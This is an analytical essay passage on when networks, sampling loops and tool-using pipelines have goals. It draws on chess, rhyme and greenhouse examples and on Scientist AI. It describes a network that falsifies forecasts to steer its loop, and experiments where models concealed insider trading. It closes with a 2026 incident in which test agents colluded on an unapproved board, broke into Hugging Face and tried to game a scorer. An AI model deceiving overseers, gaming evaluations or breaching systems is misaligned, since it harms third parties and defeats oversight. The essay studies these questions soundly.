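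In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move, and the researchers wanted to know whether the network represents the rook move while it is choosing the knight move.

Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which made a direct test possible. The researchers took 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each one, they ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied the activations of one square from that run into the normal run, and measured how much the network's confidence in the winning move fell. Replacing the activations on the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) had a large effect. In the tenth layer, the average drop would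 lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing the activations on any other square had much less effect, except for squares directly involved in the alteration or the first move.

They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. A simple probe could read the later move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy.

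This is good evidence of planning within one pass. It is also some evidence of a goal, because the choice of the first move depends on a representation of what comes after it, which is more than looking up a good move. But Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, which a preference between outcomes seems to require.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) picked 609 puzzles that each had two about equally good first moves, between which Leela's network split its probability roughly in half. When he disrupted the activations for the later move in one line, the network often shifted towards the first move of the other line, as one would expect if it weighs the lines against each other. He also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players'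 moves, though the signal was weak by then. He could not determine whether the network was truly planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

A network can also rank the winning move first in a middle layer and then output a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the last. The usual look-ahead was still present. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to replace them with quiet, safe moves. When the researchers pushed the network's activations away from safe moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously "forgotten".

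Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network was simply doing what its training rewarded by running the search that produces Leela's training targets. On these puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The network also has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the cases, this output disagreed with the network's choice of move, giving a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the chosen one.

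This shows that planning is different from having a consistent goal. Leela's network can look ahead and calculate a winning move, but thousands of times it plays a different one, so testing only its final moves would underestimate what it can work out. Still, it chooses strong moves in most positions, and a preference can shape outputs without always prevailing. I would call this a fairly strong but uneven tendency to favour winning, based partly on calculation and partly on habit.

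The tendency also depends only on what the board shows. If someone changed the rules so that giving checkmate lost the game, the network would still give checkmate, because its input would not show the change.

### Rhymes

Language models produce roughly one word per pass, so one might expect a pass to involve no planning beyond the next word. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined this with a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line ended in "a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote without much planning and chose a rhyming word when it reached the end of the line.

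Researchers found that the rhyme was already active in the model at the start of the second line. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how they checked by suppressing features, which are patterns of activations that stand for concepts. Suppressing the feature for "rabbit" made the line end in "habit", and suppressing the feature for the rhyme itself made it end in "jaguar".

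A plan like this requires no memory outside the text, which serves the same purpose as the board in the chess game. Each pass takes the whole poem so far as input, so later passes can recover the intended rhyme from the first line.

Later studies on open models have had more mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model represents the rhyme before starting the line, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words leading to the rhyme. It reports evidence of both in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The representation seems to become clearer as models get larger. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared the accuracy of probes at the line break and at the first word after it. Probes were more accurate at the line break, by 0.11 in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights and by 0.38 in the one with 27 billion.

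The evidence that models choose earlier words to set up a rhyme is weaker. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers steered models towards a new rhyme, and in models with 8 to 14 billion weights this changed both the last word and the words before it. But when they gave a model the changed earlier words without the steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words had evidently done little to set up the new ending.

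*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) could not reproduce the effect in smaller models. Across 8,640 lines of verse, interventions at the line break did not change the rhyme. The study calls the finding "not recovered" rather than refuted, because Anthropic's model was a hundred to a thousand times larger and a plan might exist in a form that the tools miss. It also notes that Anthropic had found features for planned words in only about half of its poems.

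These experiments are good evidence that some large models plan rhymes, but weak evidence that they have a goal of rhyming. Human poets plan their lines, so a network that only predicts what poets write also has to anticipate the rhyme to estimate accurately how likely each word is along the way. A better test would compare how often models and poets miss rhymes. A pure predictor should miss them about as often as the poets it learned from, whereas a model with a preference for rhyming should adjust its wording to miss them less often.

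### When a rating becomes a move

In a discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected to LawZero's contrast between a chess-playing AI and a classifier. The commenter wrote that it would be easy to train an AI that merely classifies chess moves by quality. People could then make it an agent just by labeling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", the commenter argued, without any change to the model itself. We therefore learn little from knowing that a system is non-agentic from some perspective.

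Ruoss and colleagues had in effect already built this classifier, and the objection isn't quite right for their main network. That network outputs a rating for a move, such as 62%, and labelling the rating a "move" doesn't select one. Somebody still has to add the rule that picks the move with the highest rating.

The objection is much stronger against the cloned network. Its output can be described as a prediction of Stockfish's move or as a choice of move, and the probabilities are the same either way. Code that samples a move from those probabilities has no preference of its own, but the resulting player will still usually try to win. The preference for winning comes from Stockfish through the training data, and a single forward pass is enough to express it.

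Someone replying to the commenter argued that a system is generally less likely to become a dangerous agent if its training scores its outputs directly and ignores their effects. But they conceded that supervised training on the outputs of a powerful agent is an exception. The cloned chess network is a small example. Its training did not depend on the results of its own moves, yet it learned to favour winning.

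Not everyone agrees that such programs have goals. The discussion of another forum post, *Chess bots do not have goals*, includes the argument that being "goal-oriented" is not a simple concept and that some useful agents are not goal-oriented. This disagreement is partly about words, but the LessWrong exchange also produced a test that doesn't depend on labels. The test is whether a system's outputs vary with what people will do in response, as with the two doctors who react differently to the same number.

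If someone rewired the chess program to always play the network's second choice, a player that wanted to win and knew about the rewiring would rank its best move second, while a network that predicts Stockfish's moves would keep the same ranking. This test doesn't work on chess networks, because a board position can't include a description of the rewiring. "Predictor" and "player" therefore remain equally good descriptions of a single pass through the cloned network.

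If the questions are in ordinary language, a tester can ask the Predictor about the same drug twice, describing in only one version how the doctor will react to the answer, and see whether the estimate moves towards whatever gets the drug prescribed. Each answer can come from a single forward pass, without tools or memory. An unchanged estimate is weaker evidence than a shift, because the test covers only the drugs and doctors that the tester thought to ask about.

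## Many calls to the same network: sampling and search

A language model needs hundreds of forward passes to write an email. Shanahan says that a chatbot that samples words in this way "actually does something", unlike the bare model. Without the user's turns, the system is a closed loop in which the network reads only the opening prompt and the words the sampler has already drawn.

Even a closed loop can have a goal that the network's individual predictions lack. The goal can come from the people whose writing the network imitates, a prompt that assumes success, or code that keeps only some outputs.

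### Writing in character

Suppose the prompt is the opening of an email to a doctor about the new lung drug. Say that 60% of such emails in the training data come from neutral reviewers and 40% from the manufacturer's sales staff. The sampler happens to draw "Don't miss out", a phrase that one in ten of the sales emails uses at this point but only one in 200 of the reviewers' emails. On the next pass this phrase is part of the input, and the odds that a salesperson is writing have become

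0.4 × 0.1 : 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.04 : 0.003,

or about 93%. From here on, nearly every word will be one that a salesperson would choose. Nobody asked for a sales pitch, and the network's probabilities were right at every step. A random draw settled the aim, and the text carried it forward.

Users usually give the model a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how people can use even an untuned language model in a goal-directed way by stating the goals in the input text. Each output is then a sample of what a person with those goals would presumably have written. Fornasiere and colleagues explain in a footnote that a model sampled this way often acts like an agent by imitation, "because humans are agents".

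An imitated goal can pass the test for a real one. Suppose a language model is prompted to write a salesperson's email persuading a doctor to prescribe a drug. If the prompt adds that the doctor distrusts superlatives and prescribes only after seeing trial data, the email will probably cite trial data, because a competent salesperson would. The email changes with the effect it would have on the doctor, and a preference for getting the drug prescribed explains the change. But that preference belongs to the sampling loop only while this text is in it, and the same weights will write the doctor's refusal if they are given a different opening.

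The pseudonymous writer janus called such a network a simulator. The laws of physics favour no outcome, but a person whose body obeys them can want things. Similarly, the network supplies rules for how text continues, and the characters who appear in the text can have goals. The essay *Janus Simulators* points out that a human who had to predict the text of a manuscript might phone a librarian at Oxford and ask what it said, whereas GPT, OpenAI's language model, just predicts text mechanically. The essay considers the view that a pure simulator is nothing to worry about but becomes worrying after reinforcement learning from human feedback (training towards responses that people rate highly), because it then simulates an agent whose goals may be bad. Judging by the sales email, there is reason to worry even before this training. Further training can make one character the default, but a prompt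 or an unlucky draw is enough to produce an agent for the length of a text.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds prefer to describe a chatbot as acting. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), they compare its character to the secret object in a game of 20 questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot never commits to one and only rules out the objects that don't fit each answer it gives. In the same way, it maintains a set of possible characters that shrinks as the conversation goes on. They don't mean that the network explicitly represents these characters. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that a user can also rewind a conversation and run it again differently.

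Someone who tests a loop for goals with a single conversation sees only one of the characters that the prompt allows. If they ran the drug email a thousand times from its opening, about 400 runs would turn into sales pitches. The claim "This loop has the goal of selling the drug" would be true only of those runs.

Imitation also limits how well the loop pursues the goal. A faithful imitation of chess beginners tries to win and usually plays badly.

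### Asking for a win

A prompt that states the outcome can push a predictor beyond typical human performance. Suppose a network has learned to predict moves from human games. In a certain position, White plays move A 90% of the time and move B 10%. White wins 20% of the games with A and 80% of the games with B. A developer puts "White won this game" at the top of the text.

The chance that White chose a move and went on to win is p(move) × p(win | move). Dividing by the overall chance of a win gives Bayes' rule:

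p(move | win) = p(move) × p(win | move) / p(win)

Since p(win) is the same for both moves, only the product matters:

p(move | win) ∝ p(move) × p(win | move)

The product is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for A and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for B, so B's share is 0.08/0.26, or 31%. The probability of B, the better move, has risen from 10% to 31%, although the network is still only predicting. Its prediction is correct, because B was the move played in 31% of the games that White won from this position.

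If the header says that White lost, move B's share falls below 3%. The loop plays for a win or a loss depending on one word in the header, so the preference comes from whoever wrote it. The preference is weak, because the loop still plays the worse move 69% of the time when the header says that White won. That header raises its chance of winning against ordinary opponents from 26% to 38%, while a player who always chose B would win 80% of games. A move that no human ever plays keeps a share of zero, however often it would win.

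In a closed loop, the sampler also writes Black's moves, and the header makes those worse. White will win nearly every game in the text, partly because White plays better and partly because Black blunders. A loop that continues the case history of "a patient who recovered fully" will likewise describe somewhat better treatment and a somewhat milder illness, but only the better treatment would help a real patient. Success inside a closed loop therefore overstates how well the loop's choices would work outside it.

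*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that if someone asks Scientist AI for plans of action, sampling high-probability plans "might mimic reward maximization". Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that users of a public version be allowed to ask only for facts, and not how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD.

These rules would block the most direct way to imitate an agent, but conditioning on success doesn't require an agent. A user could ask which chemical fragment is likely to come next in a molecule that binds to a certain protein, draw a fragment according to the stated probabilities, and repeat until the molecule is complete. This procedure produces molecules for a purpose, even though every question is about chemistry. Protection against dangerous uses would have to come from another LawZero proposal, a second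 copy of Scientist AI that filters out queries likely to cause significant harm.

### Picking the best of many

In best-of-n sampling, the network writes n complete answers, a scorer rates them, and a line of code keeps the answer with the highest rating. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n scores is below x only if all n are, which has probability xⁿ. The expected best score is therefore

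∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1).

The expected highest score is 0.5 for one draw and 0.94 for sixteen. If the code kept the lowest score instead, the expected result for sixteen draws would be 0.06 with the same network, so the preference is in the scorer and the rule that uses it.

Selection can change a system's output much more than conditioning can. In the chess position, if a scorer rates B above A, the system selects B whenever at least one of sixteen draws is B, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%.

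Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers favours whatever the scorer measures, including its mistakes. If the scores were uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest of sixteen would average 0.94, but the chosen answer would be no better on average than a single draw. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the term "false treasures" for high rewards that an optimiser finds in an overconfident model but that don't exist in reality.

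Search applies selection at every step instead of once at the end. A well-known measurement of its effect comes from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which learned entirely from games against itself (DeepMind, 2017). The program's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.

The search then simulates many continuations. At each position, it follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers: the average estimate for the positions it has reached through that move, and a bonus for moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network to evaluate that position and updates the averages along the path. After 1,600 simulations, the number used in training, the program chooses its move based on how many simulations began with each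 option.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares the finished program with its bare network, which played its most probable move without searching. At five seconds a move, the program with search had a rating of 5,185 and the bare network 3,055. On the paper's rating scale, a 200-point lead means winning 75% of games. The 2,130-point lead here would mean odds of more than 100,000 to one, if the scale still holds across so wide a gap.

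The bare network had already learned to favour winning moves. The search made it far better at finding them but did not supply the goal. Without search, the network's rating was close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015 with the help of search. Training had adjusted the bare network's move probabilities to match the choices of the search, and its estimates to match who won. With the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, by contrast, the preference came from the rule that picked the highest-rated move. A big gain in performance from adding a loop therefore doesn't show where the preference came from.

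### Averaging instead of picking

AlphaGo Zero's search averages to estimate how good a move is, and selects which moves to explore and play. Scientist AI is supposed to rely mainly on averaging over the statements its Explainer proposes.

Averaging over the two theories of the lung disease, one at 70% and one at 30%, gave the drug a 0.62 chance of working. Unlike averaging, a loop that keeps only one theory can give different answers depending on how it selects. It would report 0.8 if it kept the likelier theory or the one that suited the manufacturer, and 0.2 if it kept the one that suited a competitor.

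The Explainer still chooses which statements enter the average. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, however, it does not choose whether they are true, because the Predictor supplies those probabilities. This limits the Explainer's influence for a mathematical reason. For any statement z, consistent probabilities satisfy

Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) × Q(y | x, not z).

If the Predictor's answers were perfectly consistent, every choice of z would lead to the same result, so a biased Explainer could not change it.

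A real network will be slightly inconsistent. Suppose that averaging over whether inflammation is the main cause gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, while averaging over whether the symptoms began recently gives 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.71. The two results should agree, so at least one is wrong. An Explainer that favoured the drug could always raise the question of when the symptoms began, and the resulting 0.71 would persuade a doctor who prescribes above 0.7. The average would then reflect the Explainer's goal even though the Predictor had no preference.

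Bengio and colleagues give two replies to worries like this. Training penalises inconsistency, which shrinks the gap, and the Explainer must put its reasoning into words, so people can inspect it for signs of an agenda. The second reply is weaker in this example because "The symptoms began recently" is an ordinary medical statement. An auditor would notice the bias only by comparing many questions and seeing which statements the Explainer left out.

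Averaging also works only for outputs such as probabilities. You can't average two molecules or two plans, so a system that outputs a molecule or a plan has to pick one. A generative flow network (GFlowNet) picks at random, with each candidate's probability proportional to its score. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) introduced the method and treats the probabilities like water flowing through pipes.

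Suppose three molecules are possible, with scores of 1, 2 and 7. The first two start with fragment A and the third with fragment B. Of a total flow of 10, 3 units go through A and 7 through B, and the flow through A then splits into 1 and 2. A generator that follows each branch in proportion to its flow makes the three molecules 10%, 20% and 70% of the time, whereas a maximiser would make the third one every time.

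Bengio and his co-authors want to use GFlowNets to propose theories, scoring each one by its simplicity (its prior probability) multiplied by how well it predicts the data. Sampling theories this way avoids relying on a single explanation. It also involves no preference about the world, because the score doesn't depend on what happens after somebody reads the theory.

The same method that finds likely explanations will find winning moves if the score measures success. The score for a theory is p(theory) × p(data | theory), and the score for the chess move was p(move) × p(win | move), with "win" in place of the data. Sampling moves in proportion to their scores, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one, weakens the preference for winning moves but doesn't remove it.

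A developer can also easily strengthen the preference. If the three molecules' scores are squared before drawing, the best one comes up 91% of the time, and if they are raised to the fourth power, it comes up 99% of the time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions that changing this setting, called the temperature, can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimiser. So the important question about a proportional sampler is what its score measures.

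LawZero's 2025 paper proposes a generator that draws scientific experiments more often the more they would reveal about competing theories. An experiment's score depends on what would happen if people ran it. Fornasiere and colleagues, however, write that Scientist AI has no drive to resolve uncertainty through experiments and averages over theories that fit equally well. Both descriptions can be true if "Scientist AI" does not include the experiment generator, but a product that contained both Scientist AI and the generator would have a mild preference for informative outcomes.

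Some selection remains even when the output is a probability. If a forecast influences the event it predicts, several different forecasts may each come true once released. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing among them without regard to consequences, such as by taking the least committal one. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to choose the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, if the rule is explicit and people audit it. This gives the scaffold a goal, though an openly stated one, because the rule selects for one outcome over another.

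### Training the generator on success

Selection can also change the network itself. Suppose the developer of the chess network has it play many games against ordinary opponents, keeps the games it wins and retrains it on those. Each round multiplies the odds of B over A by four, because B wins four times as often. Without any header, the share of B rises from 10% to 31% after one round, then to 64%, 88% and 97% after the next three. The developer can then remove the filter, and the preference for winning moves will remain in the weights.

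Developers train reasoning models in a broadly similar way: the models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and the training rewards correct answers. As with the sales email, an aim that appears early in the text can shape everything that follows, and the training strengthens whichever lines of thought tend to earn the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* contrasts Scientist AI's planned explanations with those of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Scientist AI would score an explanation by how probable its statements are together, so an explanation could not score highly just by leading to a welcome conclusion.

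What the Explainer learns from being trained on success depends on how success is defined. If it is rewarded when its statements make the Predictor more accurate, it learns to raise relevant considerations. If it is rewarded when doctors prescribe the drug, it learns to find questions on which the Predictor's inconsistencies favour the drug. Bengio and colleagues set a rule for learned components that choose which tools to call, which are a similar case. Success for these components should mean improving the Predictor's training objective, never achieving some effect in the world.

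Fornasiere and colleagues are less strict about the generator, since a neutral estimator has to approve what it produces. That protection depends partly on how many attempts the generator gets. Suppose the estimator wrongly approves one misleading argument in a hundred, and its errors are independent. If the loop lets the generator try a hundred misleading arguments, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A generator that has learned from earlier approvals where the estimator makes mistakes would need fewer attempts.

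## Pipelines with memory, tools and a task

A misleading argument that an estimator fails to catch is still only text. In a pipeline, however, a scaffold acts on the network's answers and feeds the results back to it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes this loop as a way a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent.

Suppose a grower wants to keep a greenhouse below 25°C and connects a network to a thermometer, a heater, a vent and a set of blinds. The pipeline runs in a loop:

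1. The scaffold writes a query with the task, the available actions and a log of what has happened so far.
2. The network answers.
3. The scaffold turns the answer into an action, such as opening the vent.
4. The scaffold reads the thermometer and adds the result to the log.
5. The scaffold goes back to the first step, unless the day is over.

At noon the scaffold opens the vent, and the vent jams. The network is not running when this happens and has no memory of its last answer. Ten minutes later, the next query includes the log line "vent opened, temperature up from 23 to 24", and the network answers that a competent gardener would now draw the blinds. The pipeline keeps working towards a cool greenhouse because the scaffold repeats the task in every query and logs what has failed.

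The scaffold can query the network in two ways. It can query what a skilled gardener would do next to keep the greenhouse below 25°C, in which case the network imitates a person with that aim and the preference comes from the wording of the query. Or it can query how likely the greenhouse is to exceed 25°C after each possible action, and then select an action itself. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that public users should be able to ask only for facts, which would block the gardener query but not the temperature query.

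### One predictor, three loops

Suppose the network accurately estimates that the greenhouse has a 0.8 chance of exceeding 25°C within the next hour if the scaffold turns on the heater, 0.4 if it waits and 0.1 if it opens the vent.

Three loops use the same network, which gives each action a number. The warming loop takes the action with the highest number, so it heats. The cooling loop takes the action with the lowest, so it vents. These two loops differ by one word of code, and both select actions much as best-of-n sampling selects texts. The printing loop only displays the numbers. Since the network and its outputs are the same in all three, the goal must come from the rule that selects an action.

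Both of these loops meet the definition of having a goal. If an electrician swapped the wires of the heater and the vent, and the query mentioned the swap, the network's numbers for the two switches would swap too. The cooling loop would then press the switch marked "heater". The thermostat with the altered heater could not adjust like this. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that an agent that kept succeeding after such rewirings would need a model of which mechanism does what. In the greenhouse, the network provides that model and the rule provides the goal.

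A pipeline can also use the same numbers to veto actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from another agent's planned action and blocks the action if the chance is too high. With a limit of 0.5, a greenhouse guardrail would block heating and allow both waiting and venting. This pipeline also has a goal, but a weak one, because it doesn't favour venting over waiting.

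### Changing the loop to test the predictor

Another network might know just as much but favour a cool greenhouse. If each query describes the loop, this network can give accurate numbers in the cooling loop, because that loop will vent anyway. In the warming loop, accurate numbers would lead to heating, so the network understates the chances for heating and for waiting enough to give venting the highest number.

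| Network | Loop | Stated chance: heat / wait / vent | Action | True chance of exceeding 25°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Warming | 0.8 / 0.4 / 0.1 | Heat | 0.8 |
| Accurate | Cooling | 0.8 / 0.4 / 0.1 | Vent | 0.1 |
| Favours cool | Warming | 0.05 / 0.08 / 0.1 | Vent | 0.1 |
| Favours cool | Cooling | 0.8 / 0.4 / 0.1 | Vent | 0.1 |

The table suggests a test in which the network stays the same but the loop uses its answers differently. The accurate network's answers stay the same and the temperature changes, whereas the answers of the network that favours a cool greenhouse change and the temperature stays the same.

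Checking the forecasts against the thermometer would not reveal that some of them are false. In the warming loop, the network gives false forecasts only for heating and waiting, and the loop never does either. It always vents, and the greenhouse then exceeds 25°C a tenth of the time, as forecast. The grower could expose the false forecasts by occasionally heating at random, or without any heating by comparing the network's answers to the two loops.

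The printing loop wouldn't catch it either. If nobody acts on the numbers, false ones achieve nothing, so the network can give accurate ones. Passing a test in isolation is therefore weak evidence about how a network will answer inside a pipeline.

The test also depends on the network being able to tell the loops apart. Suppose it thinks it is in the warming loop with probability b. Accurate numbers lead to heating in the warming loop and venting in the cooling loop, so the chance of exceeding 25°C is

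0.8b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.7b.

The false numbers lead to venting in the warming loop and heating in the cooling loop, which gives

0.1b + 0.8(1 − b) = 0.8 − 0.7b.

The false numbers keep the greenhouse cooler only if b is above 0.5. A network that can't tell the loops apart has the same b in both, so it gives the same answers and the comparison shows no difference.

The questions also need to cover only the time before the next decision, here the next hour. If the grower asks whether the greenhouse will exceed 25°C at any time today, the accurate probability for "heat now" is higher in the warming loop, because that loop will heat again later.

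Even a clear shift doesn't show which outcome the network favours. Levine notes that an agent's goal and its model of the world can't both be inferred from behaviour alone, because many pairs of the two fit the same behaviour. In the greenhouse example, a network that favours warmth but has the two loops mixed up would give exactly the answers in the last two rows of the table. The tester therefore has to check what the network believes about the loops before concluding that it favours the cold.

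*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports similar experiments on two open language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played Alpha, an automated trader that had traded on an inside tip, and had to answer whether it had received non-public information. In one version Alpha lost its gains by admitting the tip, and in the other it lost them by concealing it. Shkolnikov then told the models that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns. A model pursuing that objective should conceal more when concealment keeps the gains and less when it loses them. With positively worded questions, Gemma's preference for concealment rose in both versions, by 12 percentage points when concealment kept the gains and by 3 when it lost them. Qwen's rose by 9 and 4 points.

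This looks more like an imitation of how a greedy trader talks than an attempt to make money. But Shkolnikov calls the comparison exploratory because the models did not pass the checks of whether they understood the payoff rule. A model that misread the rule could produce the same numbers. The models did respond to a different consequence. With no money at stake, they favoured concealment more if Alpha's manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, although most of the effect disappeared when the questions were worded negatively.

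### Does a good answer amount to wanting?

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argued that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The post uses "want" in a behaviourist sense, meaning that a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

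Soares argues that long plans keep running into obstacles. A system that drifts towards a new target at each obstacle will not reliably reach its original target, so a system that does must keep turning back towards it. Soares adds, with less argument, that this target need not be what the developers trained for or what the user requested. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them, and then invented birth control. A system that had learned to get around every obstacle might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

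In Soares's sense of "wants", the greenhouse pipeline with the jammed vent wants a cool greenhouse, but the accurate network inside it does not, because that network works equally well in the loop that warms the greenhouse.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, made much the same distinction in reply. A system may be good at answering "Which action would maximize the expected amount of X?" without wanting X, or anything else, in the sense that matters for AI risk. Christiano would ask the same system about Y and see whether it still steers towards X. If it gives equally good advice about Y, it is only skilled at predicting the results of actions, and whoever writes the prompt decides how to use that skill. This is the greenhouse test, except that the question changes instead of the loop. When someone asks how best to warm the greenhouse and then how best to cool it, the accurate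 network recommends heating and then venting, while the network that favours a cool greenhouse recommends venting both times.

Christiano also thought the argument shifted between two meanings of "want". One can define "want" so that any pipeline that completes a long task wanted to complete it. But the usual arguments about AI risk concern wants that people cannot control or test for, and the definition does not show that the pipeline has those. Christiano expected more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but thought Soares overstated the connection between wanting and completing long tasks.

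The rest of the discussion was largely about where to draw the boundary. One commenter held that a system that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe but would still count as wanting. Another proposed drawing one box around the language model and a second around the model and its scaffold, and thought that only the second might contain a worrying kind of wanting. That commenter also described how the model and scaffold together could become dangerous even if developers never train a network with goals about the outside world. Harder tasks require a pipeline to overcome more obstacles without help, so developers keep giving it more freedom to act.

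I think Soares is right about pipelines and Christiano is right that this does not settle anything about the network. Soares argued in an earlier comment that no one can write out a full plan for a chaotic world in advance. If each of twenty experiments could have ten results, a plan covering every case would need 10²⁰ branches. A commenter replied that a scaffold can query the network for the best next action after each result. The scaffold then corrects course towards the target, and the network only has to answer one question at a time. Soares's separate claim about unintended targets concerns preferences that training might put into the network itself, which no argument about scaffolds can rule out.

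When Soares wrote the post, AI systems were poor at long tasks. By May 2026, according to Levine, they succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours. That success doesn't settle the disagreement between Soares and Christiano, which is about who controls the target a pipeline pursues. Both would expect a pipeline that finishes such a task to have kept to a target.

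Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) that people expect intelligent systems to have drives because every intelligent creature they have met evolved. Animals that failed to keep themselves alive left no descendants, so self-preservation underlies everything else an animal does. Training selects a network's weights for doing well on tasks, not for the network's own survival, so a system trained to win a game, for example, has not been trained to want to play. Drexler expects the usual result to be "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

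Drexler wants to organise capable AI the way people organise large projects. Some models would draft alternative plans, others would evaluate them, people would choose one, and further models would carry out parts of the work with limited authority and resources. The plans are documents that commit nobody to anything. Yet if the whole arrangement built a dam despite floods and strikes, it would want the dam in Soares's sense. Drexler's safeguard is that people can change the plan along the way, which is the control over the target that Christiano asks about.

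The essay's title is stronger than its argument. In a footnote, Drexler accepts that systems can still come to behave in goal-directed or even self-preserving ways through trial-and-error learning, imitation of humans, economic pressure and "architectural choices creating persistent goal-maintenance". Drexler calls this contingent agency, because it depends on how people build and train a system, and considers it easier to prevent than a built-in drive. The greenhouse loop is close to the simplest architecture that maintains a goal, and most AI products for long tasks contain something like it. So the essay gives good reason to doubt that capable networks will have animal drives by default, but much less reason to think that pipelines will lack goals.

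### Memory that belongs to the scaffold

Shkolnikov argues that researchers often credit the model with things that the software around it supplies. In one experiment, Shkolnikov told two models to "secretly choose" one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten. Every run had the same text, and therefore the same state, up to that question, so no particular choice could have existed yet. When the text did contain a secret choice, the models put about 99.9% of their probability on it. When Shkolnikov let a model draw an option at random and added it to the text, the model kept to that option in about 99% of cases.

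In a pipeline, the scaffold keeps the text, restates the objective and calls the model again when it stops. Persistence is therefore poor evidence that the model has an objective of its own. Shkolnikov suggests removing the scaffold. If the model then stops pursuing the task, or its apparent objective changes greatly, the objective came from outside the model. If the model continues, that doesn't prove the objective is its own, since a language model with no objective also keeps writing until it produces a stop signal.

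Removing the scaffold would make the network that favours a cool greenhouse wrongly appear to have no goal. Without a loop to act on its answers, they no longer affect the temperature, and the network gives accurate numbers like the other one. Its preference shows up only when its answers have effects, so a tester should change the scaffold instead of removing it.

Shkolnikov's point about memory is right about the model but doesn't apply to the pipeline, because the log is part of the pipeline. Knowing that the objective was in a text file is little help to a grower whose greenhouse has overheated.

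### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model and describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers how the agents reasoned and worked together. The investigators, from the AI evaluation group METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts, mostly by having other AI agents read them. They warned that the AI readers probably made errors that the investigators had not caught.

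The test involved tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Many had tasks they could not complete in the required way. About 1,200 agents found one another on a message board that no human had approved, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could get a passing score anyway.

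The message board served as a memory that nobody had designed. Drawing a boundary around each agent would give 1,200 separate pipelines, but the board joined them into one larger pipeline, in which conclusions one agent posted became part of another agent's input.

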